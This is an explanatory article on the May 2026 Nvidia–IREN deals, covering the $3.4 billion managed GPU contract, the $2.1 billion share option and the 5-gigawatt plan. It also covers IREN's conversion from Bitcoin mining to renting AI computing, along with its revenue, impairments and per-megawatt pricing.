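# The Nvidia–IREN partnership of May 2026: the cloud contract, the share option and the 5-gigawatt plan

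## What Nvidia and IREN announced in May 2026

On May 7, 2026, the chip designer Nvidia and the data-center company IREN announced a partnership to build up to 5 gigawatts of AI computing sites. The partnership included a five-year right for Nvidia to buy up to $2.1 billion of IREN's shares. The same evening, IREN disclosed a $3.4 billion, five-year contract to rent computing to Nvidia. Later in May, IREN agreed to buy about $1.6 billion of machines containing Nvidia chips from the computer maker Dell. Nvidia is therefore both a supplier to IREN and its customer, and may one day become a shareholder. The trade-press article *Nvidia takes $2.1bn stake option in IREN* (Capacity, 2026) called the combination of customer and prospective shareholder "an unusual structural alignment".

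### The two companies

Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, designs most of the chips on which companies train and run AI models. These chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which carry out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built them to draw computer graphics, but the same ability suits the arithmetic inside AI models. The GPUs in the IREN agreements are from the Blackwell generation. *IREN Jumps 7% on $3.4 Billion NVIDIA AI Cloud Deal* (Moadel, 2026) put Nvidia's market value near $5.14 trillion on the day of the announcement, about 250 times that of IREN.

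IREN began in 2018 as an Australian Bitcoin miner named Iris Energy. Bitcoin miners use a great deal of electricity to run specialized machines that compete for newly issued coins. The company took its present name in 2024 and started buying GPUs to rent out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center firm IREN’s stock soars after it strikes $2.1B deal* (2026). By May 2026 it had about 23,000 GPUs in the United States and Canada, and a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft from the previous November. Mining still brought in $111.2 million of the $144.8 million in revenue that IREN earned from January to March, and AI computing brought in the other $33.6 million. In November, EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $228 million, most of it now from AI.

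### Some terms

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPU computing. Microsoft also rents out GPUs, but as one part of a much broader cloud business. Large technology firms rent from neoclouds because this gives them computing power without the work of building new data centers, according to Kachwala (2026) in the Reuters report *Nvidia to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN*.

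The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A figure in either unit can refer to a running data center, a building site or only a grid connection. The figures in IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026), which carried the company's results on May 7, range from 60 megawatts of existing buildings for the Nvidia contract, through 480 megawatts due by the end of 2026 and 1,210 megawatts planned for 2027, to 5 gigawatts of "secured power". IREN uses that term for grid capacity it counts as obtained, whether or not a data center has been built there. The computing that Nvidia has agreed to rent would take up a little over 1 percent of the 5 gigawatts in the headline.

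"AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data center built to train and run AI models. DSX is Nvidia's reference design for such sites.

A share option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy shares at a fixed price, called the exercise price, before a fixed date. Nvidia's option lets it buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each within five years. If the shares traded at $90, Nvidia could buy them at $70 and gain $20 on each, or $600 million in total. If they stayed below $70 for the full five years, Nvidia would have no reason to buy and the option would lapse. IREN calls the option "investment rights" in its filings, and the press often calls it a warrant.

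ARR, or annualized run-rate revenue, is what a company would earn in a year at a given rate. IREN calculates it by multiplying the hourly price of its contracted GPUs by the 8,760 hours in a year. An earlier target of more than $500 million from about 23,000 GPUs works out to roughly $2.50 per GPU per hour.

IREN publishes operating, contracted and target versions of ARR. On May 7 it reported $3.1 billion of ARR under contract and a target of $3.7 billion for the end of 2026. Probably only about $2.4 billion of that target was under contract in May, because the contracted figure includes Nvidia work that starts in early 2027. The notes to the filing break the contracted figure into $1.9 billion a year from Microsoft, $0.7 billion from Nvidia and $0.5 billion from GPUs at Prince George in British Columbia. When IREN later ordered the machines for the Nvidia work, it raised its expected ARR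 by the same $0.7 billion, from $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion, which suggests that the original target excluded that work. Neither the contracted figure nor the target measured current revenue. Operating ARR, which covers GPUs already at work, had reached $1 billion by the November results, after doubling in a quarter.

### The sequence of announcements

On Friday, May 1, IREN (2026) announced that it had energized Sweetwater 1, a 1.4-gigawatt site in Texas that is the larger part of a planned 2-gigawatt campus. This means the site's high-voltage substation now has a live connection to the Texas grid, though the site is not yet drawing 1.4 gigawatts. IREN expects to draw more power in stages as it builds and tests data centers there.

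On May 5 IREN agreed to buy Mirantis, which makes software for running cloud computing systems and supports its business users. IREN (2026) put the price at about $625 million, payable in its own shares. The purchase is relevant to the Nvidia contract because Nvidia is renting a managed service, including the software and staff to run it, whereas IREN had mostly rented out bare machines.

Four pieces of news came out on Thursday, May 7. One was that IREN would make another acquisition, buying Nostrum Group, a Spanish data center developer with about 490 megawatts of grid-connected power. According to IREN (2026), this brought its power portfolio to 5 gigawatts. The "up to 5 gigawatts" in the Nvidia partnership therefore matches IREN's entire portfolio, including Spanish sites it did not yet own. IREN (2026) announced on June 15 that it had completed the purchase.

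In a joint release the same day, IREN and Nvidia said they "intend to support deployment of up to 5 gigawatts" of DSX-aligned infrastructure across IREN's sites "over time" (NVIDIA, 2026). They expect to concentrate on Sweetwater, which would serve as a flagship for the design, and to rent the computing to AI companies, startups and other businesses. They gave no completion date, number of GPUs or construction cost, and the only dollar figure in the release is for the share option. A legal notice at the end describes IREN's forward-looking statements as "neither promises nor guarantees", which is routine wording in the United States but also an accurate description of the 5-gigawatt plan.

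The joint release also leaves out the $3.4 billion cloud contract, which IREN announced separately. Quartz reported that the contract gives Nvidia managed GPU computing for its own AI work and research, on air-cooled Blackwell systems at IREN's campus in Childress, Texas. IREN issued the option "as part of the partnership", according to the release, and the companies did not present it as a term of the cloud contract.

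IREN also reported its quarterly results that evening. Revenue had fallen from $184.7 million in the previous quarter to $144.8 million, and the net loss had grown from $155.4 million to $247.8 million. The company was switching off mining machines before the GPUs replacing them had started generating revenue, and the average price of Bitcoin had also dropped. Non-cash write-downs, mainly on the retired mining machines, made up $140.4 million of the loss.

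On May 15 IREN closed a $3 billion sale of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, according to The Energy Mag's *IREN Signs $1.6 Billion Agreement with Dell for Blackwell AI Infrastructure* (2026). IREN signed the Dell agreement on May 19 and announced it on May 26. Dell will supply air-cooled Blackwell systems for Childress, with payment due after shipment. IREN will use them to serve Nvidia and aims to have them running in early 2027. Reuters' widely reprinted *IREN to buy Blackwell systems from Dell for about $1.6 billion* (2026) mistakenly described the $3.4 billion cloud contract as one with Dell rather than Nvidia.

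May thus produced four agreements or plans between these companies, and they differ a good deal in how firmly they bind anyone.

| Agreement or plan | Who pays whom | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract, announced May 7 | Nvidia pays IREN | About $3.4 billion over five years | Binding contract |
| Share option, announced May 7 | Nvidia pays IREN, if it chooses to buy | Up to $2.1 billion | Right for Nvidia, with no duty to buy |
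| 5-gigawatt plan, announced May 7 | No payment specified | No sum given | Stated intention |
| Dell purchase, signed May 19 | IREN pays Dell | About $1.6 billion | Binding contract |

### The $2.1 billion is not an investment yet

Nvidia would pay $2.1 billion if it used its whole option to buy 30 million IREN shares at $70 each. It may use part of the option or none. The right also depends on conditions, including regulatory ones, and it vests (becomes usable) in parts as IREN deploys GPUs. Much of the early coverage wrongly treated the money as already promised. Kachwala wrote that Nvidia "will invest up to $2.1 billion" in IREN, and SiliconANGLE wrote that IREN had "secured a $2.1 billion commitment".

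IREN's wording may have encouraged the mistake. A note in its filing begins "The investment will be made pursuant to a Securities Purchase Agreement", and the qualification that the proceeds depend on full exercise appears only later, in brackets. Under that agreement, IREN sold Nvidia the right to buy shares, and Nvidia would receive the shares only if it exercised that right. Quartz and Capacity both reported this correctly on the first day.

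Nvidia obtained the right to buy IREN shares at $70 later, when it will know whether they are worth more. Moadel took that price, well above the $57 market price at the time, as a signal of Nvidia's conviction about IREN's future. This seems too generous, since Nvidia has not committed to paying it. Capacity more persuasively described the option as a way for Nvidia to limit its near-term commitment while staying close to a growing builder of data centers. IREN therefore cannot count on the $2.1 billion when it plans how to pay for construction. In its May 7 filing, it expected to meet near-term spending from $2.6 billion of cash, its operating income, loans against GPUs and other financing.

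### How the shares moved

IREN's shares closed at $56.85 on May 7, before the partnership became public. They rose 27 percent to $72.28 in after-hours trading and then eased to $69.45, according to Infomarine's *IREN Shares Jump as Nvidia Deal Sharpens Bitcoin Miner’s AI Pivot*. Prices can swing widely after hours because few shares change hands, and most of this gain did not last. Kachwala's report, time-stamped 5:01 p.m., put the rise at around 9 percent. Capital Brief's *IREN shares lift after securing $4.7b AI cloud contract from Nvidia* put it at 5 percent at 7:28 p.m. in New York, and SiliconANGLE's article of 8:59 p.m. put it at 8 percent.

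The next day's regular trading is the better guide because far more people took part. MarketBeat's *IREN (IREN) Stock Price, News & Analysis* shows that the shares traded between $57.91 and $65.61 on May 8 and closed at $61.20, up $4.35 or 7.65 percent. Volume was about 110 million shares, compared with the usual 41 million. The rise added about $1.4 billion to IREN's market value.

It is hard to say how much of this the partnership caused, because investors were reacting to several announcements at once, including poor quarterly results. Analysts had expected revenue of about $220 million and a loss of $52.9 million, according to figures Quartz took from MarketWatch. Revenue was about a third lower than that, and the loss was more than four times as large. If those results lowered the share price, as they probably did, the good news was worth more than 7.65 percent to investors. But the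 good news included a signed $3.4 billion contract, and a buyer on Friday might have been paying for that contract while giving the 5-gigawatt plan no value. An American Banking News headline carried by MarketBeat gave another explanation, that an analyst had upgraded the stock.

The size of the share-price gain also depends on the starting date. IREN's shares rose 34 percent in the three trading days before May 7, from a close of $45.66 on May 1 to $60.98 on May 6, according to Twelve Data's *Historical data*. Some of that rise followed the Sweetwater news. The Energy Mag's *IREN Rallies 11% on Sweetwater Energization Milestone Amid AI Power Race* (2026) reported an 11 percent jump on May 4, though the gain had shrunk to about 8 percent by the close. The price of Bitcoin was also recovering that day, and other miners' shares rose with it. On May 7, IREN fell almost 7 percent during regular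 trading, hours before the announcement. Friday's close of $61.20 was only 22 cents above Wednesday's, so Friday's gain did little more than reverse Thursday's loss. The shares were still $8.80 below the price at which Nvidia may buy them.

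## How IREN moved from Bitcoin mining to renting out AI chips

IREN, then called Iris Energy, spent its first five years almost entirely on Bitcoin mining, and its results were erratic. In fiscal 2023 (IREN's fiscal years end on June 30), it earned $76 million in revenue and wrote down its assets by $105 million, according to edgar.tools.

IREN earned its first revenue from AI computing, $3.1 million, in fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025, IREN (2025) reported $16.4 million from AI, about 3 percent of its revenue. By then it had 1,900 GPUs, up from about 800 a year earlier. Its mining capacity had grown much faster, from 10 to 50 exahashes per second. An exahash is a quintillion guesses at the number that wins the next batch of bitcoins, and a miner wins coins roughly in proportion to its share of all guesses.

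IREN had already decided to stop expanding its mines at about that size. When its capacity was 35 exahashes, the company said in an update carried by getquin that it would pause at 52 and concentrate on AI. But in August 2025 it was still mainly a miner. It estimated that mining would bring in over $1 billion a year at the Bitcoin price of the time, compared with $200 million to $250 million from the 10,900 GPUs it planned to have by December.

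In the same results, IREN reported that it had obtained "Preferred Partner" status, a tier in Nvidia's program for companies that sell or host its products. This was an early formal link between the two companies. IREN covered it in one line and did not mention any discount, guaranteed chip supply or investment.

### The Microsoft contract

On November 3, 2025, IREN (2025) announced a five-year contract, worth about $9.7 billion, to supply Microsoft with computing on Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Signs $9.7 Billion Deal With Data Center Firm IREN* (2025), the deal made Microsoft IREN's largest customer. The GPUs are for Microsoft's use alone and go into four new buildings at Childress, Horizon 1 to 4, with a combined 200 megawatts of power for the computers. IREN originally aimed to finish the first building in late 2025 but handed it over in August 2026.

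Microsoft pays 20 percent of the contract value in advance, in stages as each batch of GPUs comes due. TechInformed, drawing on IREN's regulatory filing, reported that Microsoft gets this money back as a credit after the 24th month of service. The advance is in effect a loan to IREN while it builds, and totals about $1.94 billion, the same amount IREN expects to earn from the contract in a full year.

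IREN agreed to buy the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion, which leaves $3.9 billion of the contract's proceeds over five years for buildings, electricity, staff and interest. IREN also keeps whatever the GPUs are worth at the end of that period. The contract gave IREN a large customer with excellent credit, but it committed the company to a hardware order more than eleven times its annual revenue of $501 million.

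### What a mine and an AI data center have in common

A miner's power supply is the main thing it can reuse. A large mine already has land, a high-voltage grid connection, and the substations and transformers that lower the voltage to a usable level. These can take years to obtain, whereas a company with money can order computers much sooner. The Energy Mag reported that IREN was retiring mining machines to reuse the electrical equipment and building shells.

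How much IREN reuses from its mining operations depends on the site. In British Columbia, it has been replacing mining machines with GPUs inside existing halls, and in 2025 it estimated that its 160 megawatts there could support more than 60,000 Blackwell GPUs. At Childress, it is constructing new buildings for Microsoft and reusing little beyond the land and the power supply.

Moving from Bitcoin mining to AI means replacing the computers themselves. Mining machines run on ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which are chips designed for a single task. A mining ASIC does only the calculation Bitcoin requires and cannot train or run an AI model.

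AI chips also need different cooling and networking. Fans are enough for most mining machines, but the GB300 systems that Microsoft is renting hold 72 GPUs in each cabinet and need liquid cooling. Mining machines work independently and exchange very little data, while GPUs training a large model must continually share their results. A slow network therefore leaves expensive chips idle.

Backup power also matters far more for AI computing than for mining. In a power cut, an AI customer may lose work in progress, while a mine loses only the coins it would have won in that time. Some miners earn extra money by switching off when the grid is short of power. IREN warns investors that interruptions could oblige it to pay damages or allow customers to end their contracts. It therefore planned to install generators and battery systems for all its GPUs in British Columbia, where not every mining machine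 had backup power.

Renting out AI chips needs more people, and IREN (2026) reported that its headcount nearly tripled in fiscal 2026. Its overheads, including head-office salaries and other administrative costs, rose from $136.5 million to $449.1 million. Stock awards made up $205 million of the later figure, so the increase in cash costs was smaller, though still large.

### Revenue per megawatt

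IREN went to this trouble because it earns much more per megawatt from GPUs than from mining. Its own figures allow a rough comparison.

For its August 2025 mining estimate, IREN assumed a Bitcoin price of $115,000, worldwide mining power of 928 exahashes per second and no downtime. The Bitcoin network adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes, or 52,560 a year. IREN assumed that each block would pay miners 3.225 bitcoins, including fees, for a total of about 169,500 bitcoins a year. IREN's 50 exahashes per second made up 5.4 percent of worldwide mining power, so it could expect about 9,130 of those bitcoins, worth $1.05 billion. Its data centers then had 810 megawatts of capacity, nearly all of it for mining, so mining would earn about $1.3 million per megawatt per year.

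The Microsoft contract should bring in $1.94 billion a year from 200 IT megawatts, or $9.7 million per megawatt. IT megawatts count only the power available to the computers, not cooling or electrical losses. If each one needs 1.5 megawatts from the grid, which is probably a cautious assumption, the contract would bring in about $6.5 million a year per grid megawatt, still five times what mining would earn.

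If Bitcoin fell to $80,000 and nothing else changed, the gap would widen, with mining earning $0.9 million per megawatt and GPUs about seven times as much. GPU rents have also risen. By August 2026, IREN was reporting new three-year contracts at more than $20 million per IT megawatt, about double the Microsoft rate.

GPUs bring in more revenue per megawatt than miners, but they also cost much more. The Microsoft hardware costs about $19 million per megawatt, on the same assumption about cooling and losses and before counting the buildings. In June 2025, all of IREN's physical assets, including land, mines and unfinished AI buildings, had a book value of $1.93 billion, or $2.4 million per megawatt of operating capacity. The move to GPUs therefore multiplies revenue per megawatt by about five and the money tied up in each megawatt by about eight. It makes sense only if customers keep paying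 long enough for IREN to recover that money, which is why a five-year contract with Microsoft was so valuable to the company.

Several other miners have avoided this risk by leasing out data center space. Core Scientific agreed in 2024 to house GPUs belonging to the neocloud CoreWeave, and Cipher agreed in November 2025 to lease space to Amazon's cloud business. The tenant buys the GPUs and bears the loss if they go out of date. The miner earns less per megawatt but needs much less capital. In August 2025, IREN was still offering to lease out buildings alongside its cloud service, but its large contracts since then have been for computing on GPUs it buys itself.

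### How the revenue changed

This table shows IREN's revenue in millions of dollars. The row for July to December 2025 covers two quarters, and its figures are the fiscal 2026 totals minus those for the next two quarters.

| Period | Bitcoin mining | AI cloud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 180.3 | 7.0 | 187.3 |
| July–December 2025 | 400.3 | 24.7 | 425.0 |
| January–March 2026 | 111.2 | 33.6 | 144.8 |
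| April–June 2026 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 137.2 |
| July–September 2026 | 28 | 200 | 228 |

IREN's total revenue peaked at about $240 million in the quarter to September 2025, then fell for three quarters to $137 million because mining income shrank faster than AI income grew. AI income exceeded mining income in the quarter to June 2026, but only because mining income had fallen so far.

In the next quarter, AI cloud revenue rose from $71 million to $200 million, while mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. A Chinese-language market report, 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), attributed the AI increase mainly to the delivery of Horizon 1. It reported that $135 million of the AI revenue came from services and $65 million from leases.

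The lease income probably comes from Microsoft. Split evenly across four buildings, the annual $1.94 billion is $485 million per building, or about $121 million every three months. IREN handed over Horizon 1 in August, so the building would have earned about half of that three-month amount by the end of September. If so, other customers still supplied most of IREN's AI revenue and contributed nearly as much of its growth as Microsoft did.

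Even after this jump, IREN's total revenue was about 5 percent lower than in the same quarter of 2025. The new revenue should be steadier, though, because customers have agreed to pay fixed sums over several years. Quartr's *IREN Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) reported a backlog of $20.3 billion, meaning revenue expected from signed contracts but not yet earned. About two-thirds of it was due from customers with investment-grade credit ratings. Microsoft and Nvidia probably account for nearly all of that share, since their contracts were originally worth $13.1 billion together.

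IREN expects to have largely finished the conversion by December 31, 2026. It will keep a small amount of mining going through 2027.

### The cost of converting

An impairment is a reduction in an asset's recorded value, made when a company no longer expects to recover that value by using or selling the asset. Suppose a miner buys a machine for $5,000 and has already counted $1,000 of that as an expense, leaving a recorded value of $4,000. If it then retires the machine and can sell it for only $500, it records an impairment of $3,500. The impairment uses no cash, because the company paid for the machine earlier, but the loss is real because the machine will never earn back its price.

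IREN recorded $638.8 million of impairments in fiscal 2026, mainly on mining hardware, including $450.4 million in the last quarter. Many of the machines were probably quite new. The company had spent $799.2 million on computer hardware in fiscal 2025, when its mining capacity grew fivefold. It had only 1,900 GPUs at the end of that year, so most of the money must have gone on miners. IREN also recorded a $110.6 million fall in the value of assets it was trying to sell and lost $24.9 million on disposals. If these were mostly mining equipment too, the total cost of retiring the mines was closer to $770 million.

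IREN had already spent that money when it chose to convert, so it was not a reason to keep mining. If a megawatt can earn several times as much from GPUs, IREN may do better to scrap even a working mining machine than to keep running it. The write-downs still suggest that the 2025 mining expansion was a poor investment, or at least one that the AI boom overtook very quickly.

IREN had a net loss of $702.6 million in fiscal 2026, after a profit of $86.9 million the year before. The loss would have been larger without a $558.5 million paper gain on financial instruments, which has little to do with running data centers. Before that gain and other financial items, IREN had an operating loss of $1.05 billion. Without impairments, the operating loss would still have been about $408 million, mainly because overheads and depreciation had grown faster than revenue. IREN's summary of the results gives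 the impression that the impairments caused nearly all of the net loss.

IREN prefers to highlight its adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), which was a positive $245.7 million. Depreciation spreads a machine's cost over the years a company uses it, and amortization does the same for assets such as software. IREN's adjusted version also leaves out impairments, stock awards and several other items, including the $558.5 million gain. In fiscal 2026 IREN changed the definition to also exclude the $111.8 million it had spent persuading holders of its convertible notes to exchange them early. Under the old definition, adjusted EBITDA would have been about $134 million.

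Adjusted EBITDA can help show whether existing sites bring in more than they cost to run day to day. It is a poor guide to whether the business is profitable because it leaves out depreciation and impairments, and so never includes the price of a mining machine. It will also leave out the price of the GPUs, where the sums are much larger. If IREN spreads the $5.8 billion of hardware for the Microsoft contract evenly over five years, depreciation will be about $1.16 billion a year, against the $1.94 billion a year the contract brings in. The gap between the two measures was already wide in the quarter to September 2026, when adjusted EBITDA was $66 million and the net loss was $263 million. Depreciation and amortization of $148 million and stock awards of $106 million explain most of the difference.

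Customer prepayments are another reason IREN's cash flow looks healthier than its profits. Operations brought in $2.1 billion of cash in fiscal 2026, but $1.84 billion of that was an increase in deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for services they have not yet received. IREN can spend that money now, but it will not be paid again when it provides the computing.

### Why a former miner bought a software company

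A Bitcoin miner hardly needs customers. It joins a pool of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards, and it can sell its coins on an exchange the same day. A cloud company has to divide its machines among many users, keep their data separate, notice when a GPU fails and answer customers' calls at night. IREN had built some of this itself, but it had been in the cloud business for only about three years.

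Mirantis gave IREN a team that already did this work. Mirantis's main AI product, k0rdent AI, manages groups of computers and the programs that run on them. It works with bare machines, virtual machines (which let several users share one computer as if each had their own) and Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many computers. IREN said in *From Electrons to AI* (2026) that Mirantis had served more than 1,500 business customers over more than a decade. According to Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q3 2026 earnings summary*, 650 engineers would join IREN. The price of about $625 million in shares came to nearly $1 million per engineer, although IREN was also getting the software and the customers.

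Futurum Group's *Can IREN Build a Full-Stack AI Cloud?* argued that neoclouds were finding it hard to win and keep business customers with bare machines alone. The argument is convincing for a bank or manufacturer that wants to use AI but has few people who can run a GPU cluster. It applies less to Microsoft, which has its own cloud software and signed with IREN six months before the Mirantis deal. Buying Mirantis therefore makes most sense as a way for IREN to depend less on a few very large customers and charge more for each GPU. It should also help IREN serve Nvidia.

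*Foley Represents Mirantis in Completed Acquisition by IREN* (2026), from Foley & Lardner, the law firm that acted for Mirantis, confirmed the deal's completion in August. Mirantis continues to operate as a separate subsidiary. Futurum Group expects this to reassure Mirantis's existing customers, but noted that the longer-term plan for combining the two businesses was still unclear. Those customers came to Mirantis for software and support, and many may not need to rent GPUs from IREN.

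## Nvidia's $3.4 billion cloud contract with IREN

Nvidia will pay IREN about $3.4 billion over five years for the use of GPUs and the staff and software that keep them running. IREN will own the air-cooled Blackwell systems and operate them in about 60 megawatts of existing buildings at Childress, Texas. Nvidia will use them for its own AI development and research. IREN expects the service to build up from early 2027.

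Davis Polk, IREN's law firm, describes the arrangement as "dedicated GPU services" in *IREN $2.1 billion private placement*. "Dedicated" means that IREN reserves the machines for one customer. Customers with such contracts normally pay for the whole period, whether or not they use every GPU, so the income is much steadier than income from hourly rentals.

Air-cooled Blackwell servers, which usually hold eight GPUs each, can go into buildings IREN already has, whereas Microsoft's liquid-cooled systems go into new ones. IREN still has to refit the halls with better networking, but it avoids most of the construction.

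The drawback of air-cooled servers is slower communication between GPUs. A GB300 cabinet connects 72 GPUs over very fast internal links, while an air-cooled server connects only eight, and data sent between servers travels over a slower network. This matters most for training or running the largest models, and less for a research group that runs many smaller jobs at once.

### What "managed" means

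A company that rents out bare metal provides the building, power, cooling and working machines. The customer installs the operating system and GPU drivers, decides which jobs run on which machines, sets up storage, controls who can log in and watches for faults. In a managed service, the provider takes over most of this work and also answers support calls.

The difference between bare-metal and managed service is clearest when hardware fails. If one GPU fails during a training run that uses 4,000 of them, the whole run usually stops, because each GPU needs results from the others. A bare-metal customer has to find the faulty machine, take it out of use and restart the run from the last saved copy, while the provider only replaces the broken part. A managed provider would normally find and isolate the machine itself, and may restart the job too. If the run is down for an hour, the customer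 loses 4,000 GPU-hours, worth about $12,000 at $3 per GPU per hour. Large clusters often have such failures, so a provider that handles them quickly can justify a higher price.

IREN has not published the list of tasks it will perform for Nvidia. But it said in May that buying Mirantis would support delivery of the contract, which suggests it needed more software and support staff than it had.

### Why Nvidia rents its own chips

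Nvidia needs a great deal of computing because it develops AI models as well as chips. In its quarterly filing for the period to July 26, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) said that its cloud service agreements support work on its open models and its software for self-driving vehicles. Open models are ones that other people can download and run themselves. Nvidia's include Nemotron, a family of language models; Cosmos, which models the physical world; and GR00T, which is for humanoid robots. Giving these models away helps Nvidia sell chips, because their users need chips to run them.

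Nvidia could keep some of its own GPUs for this, but it would need somewhere to put them. Childress already has buildings and a grid connection. Nvidia leases some data centers, and as of July it had committed to pay $25 billion on leases that had not yet begun. It intends to use those mainly for designing and testing its own hardware.

Renting looks expensive at first, because Nvidia can obtain its own chips at cost. Nvidia reported keeping 74.8 percent of its revenue as gross profit in the quarter to October 25, so supplying itself with a system that sells for $100 would cost it roughly $25. If it instead sells the system to IREN and rents it back, it receives $100 now but then pays rent high enough to cover most of that $100, along with IREN's electricity, staff, financing and profit.

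Nvidia therefore earns the $75 markup on the sale and pays most of it back in rent. Over the full five years, it is in effect paying IREN for the building, the power and the work. This calculation is simplified, because Dell takes its own margin as the intermediary and 74.8 percent is an average across all of Nvidia's products. Nvidia can also record the sale at once but spread the rent over five years, which is partly why critics call such arrangements circular.

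A contract with Nvidia also helps IREN. Lenders are more willing to finance GPUs when a very profitable company has agreed to rent them, and IREN will probably buy more Nvidia systems if it prospers. Jon Peddie Research argued in *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27* (2026) that Nvidia increasingly has to get involved in its customers' businesses to help keep them healthy. Nvidia is probably renting because it needs the computing, and it probably chose a fast-growing neocloud partly because it wants more buyers for its chips.

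### Nvidia's other cloud commitments

The IREN contract is a small part of what Nvidia has agreed to spend on cloud computing. Nvidia's cloud service agreements totaled $26 billion in October 2025, according to the filing extracts in *Primary documents*, and $29 billion by July 26, 2026. On that date Nvidia also had $36 billion of what it calls AI cloud agreements, which work differently. This table shows when the payments are due, in billions of dollars. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 begins in February 2027, about when IREN expects to start the service.

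| Nvidia fiscal year | Cloud service agreements | AI cloud agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | 3 | 0 |
| 2028 | 8 | 6 |
| 2029 | 7 | 8 |
| 2030 | 6 | 7 |
| 2031 | 4 | 6 |
| 2032 and later | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 29 | 36 |

Under an AI cloud agreement, a neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity from the neocloud. This works much like a guarantee that the neocloud will have at least one customer. The neocloud can "unilaterally stop providing" the capacity to Nvidia if it finds another customer at a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers take the capacity, and in some cases Nvidia gets a share of what they pay.

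Nvidia does not name the companies in either group. The IREN contract is probably part of the $29 billion, because its stated purpose is Nvidia's own AI work and research. IREN's backlog also suggests this, because in November the company still counted the full $3.4 billion as revenue it expected from Nvidia, although by then it could have charged other customers considerably more. If so, the contract would make up about 12 percent of those commitments.

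If the contract were an AI cloud agreement, Nvidia might use little of the computing capacity at Childress, and IREN could rent it to other customers for more if prices rose. If it is an ordinary cloud service agreement, Nvidia gets the capacity at the agreed price, and IREN has given up any gain from rising prices.

The contract will cost Nvidia about $680 million a year, a small sum for the company. Nvidia took in that much revenue roughly every 13 hours in the quarter to October. It spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the quarter to April 26, according to NVIDIA (2026), and at that rate the contract would equal less than 3 percent of a year's research spending. For IREN, $680 million is nearly as much as its total revenue in fiscal 2026, about $707 million.

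### The price per megawatt

The contract comes to $680 million a year for 60 megawatts, or about $11.3 million per megawatt. Nvidia seems to be paying about 17 percent more than Microsoft's $9.7 million, but the two figures use different units.

Microsoft's price is per IT megawatt. IREN did not say which unit it used for the 60 megawatts at Childress, but they are most likely gross megawatts, which include cooling and electrical losses. That would leave less than 60 megawatts for the computers.

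How much of the 60 megawatts reaches Nvidia's computers depends on how efficient the buildings are. If each IT megawatt needs 1.2 gross megawatts, the computers will have 50 megawatts and the price will be $13.6 million per IT megawatt. If each needs 1.5, they will have 40 megawatts and the price will be $17 million. Nvidia is probably paying 40 to 75 percent more than Microsoft for the same amount of computing power. Even if all 60 megawatts went to the computers, Nvidia would be paying more.

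Part of the difference must pay for the managed service. Market prices had also risen in the six months between the two contracts, and they kept rising afterwards. In August, IREN was negotiating at about $25 million per IT megawatt, according to The Energy Mag. In November it reported prices of about $22 million for new five-year contracts and $40 million for a shorter one signed after the quarter ended, according to 金融界. Prices rose for older chips too, and IREN's latest contract for H100s, the generation before Blackwell, was at twice the price of its earlier one at Prince George.

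| Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year | Type of megawatt | Prepayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 2025 | $9.7 million | IT | 20% of contract value |
| Nvidia, May 2026 | $11.3 million | Probably gross | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia, converted | $13.6–17 million | IT, estimated | Not disclosed |
| Under negotiation, August 2026 | About $25 million | IT | 45–55% of GPU cost in other recent contracts |
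| New five-year contracts, November 2026 | About $22 million | IT | Not disclosed |
| New short contract, November 2026 | $40 million | IT | Not disclosed |

By November, Nvidia's price looked low. At $22 million per IT megawatt, the same Childress capacity would bring in $880 million to $1.1 billion a year, $200 million to $420 million more than Nvidia will pay. IREN could not have known in May that prices would rise rather than fall, and Nvidia's five-year commitment made it easier to raise money and attract other customers. But IREN has fixed the price of this capacity until about 2032, so shareholders can't expect these 60 megawatts to earn the latest prices.

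The price per megawatt is only a rough measure of what a customer gets. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so a customer may pay more per megawatt and still pay less for each calculation. Newer chips also tend to cost more, so a higher rent does not always mean a higher profit for IREN.

IREN did not give the number of GPUs when it announced the contract, so the price per GPU is harder to work out. At the density IREN had estimated for its British Columbia sites, 60 megawatts at Childress would hold at least 22,500 GPUs, and Nvidia would pay no more than about $3.45 per GPU per hour. IREN expected about $1.8 billion a year from some 74,000 other GPUs in British Columbia and at Childress, or roughly $2.80 per GPU per hour. Those GPUs probably include older and cheaper chips, so the price gap does not show exactly how much IREN charges for managing the service.

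The share option may also lower the effective price. The joint release in May presented the option as part of the wider partnership, but Davis Polk wrote that IREN issued it "in connection with" the agreement to provide GPU services. If the option was partly a reward for signing the cloud contract, IREN is giving back some of the $3.4 billion through the option. Each $100 million of the option's value at issue would lower the effective price by $20 million a year, or about 3 percent.

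### Prepayment

Prepayment is worth more to IREN than the same amount paid monthly, because IREN has to buy the GPUs before it can earn money from them. IREN did not mention any prepayment from Nvidia when it announced the contract. A 20 percent advance, like Microsoft's, would be $680 million.

IREN later reported that recent customers had prepaid 45 to 55 percent of the cost of the GPUs, not of the contract. Microsoft's $1.94 billion prepayment was about 33 percent of its $5.8 billion hardware order, so the newer customers are paying a larger share in advance, though by less than the percentages suggest. It is unclear whether Nvidia is one of them.

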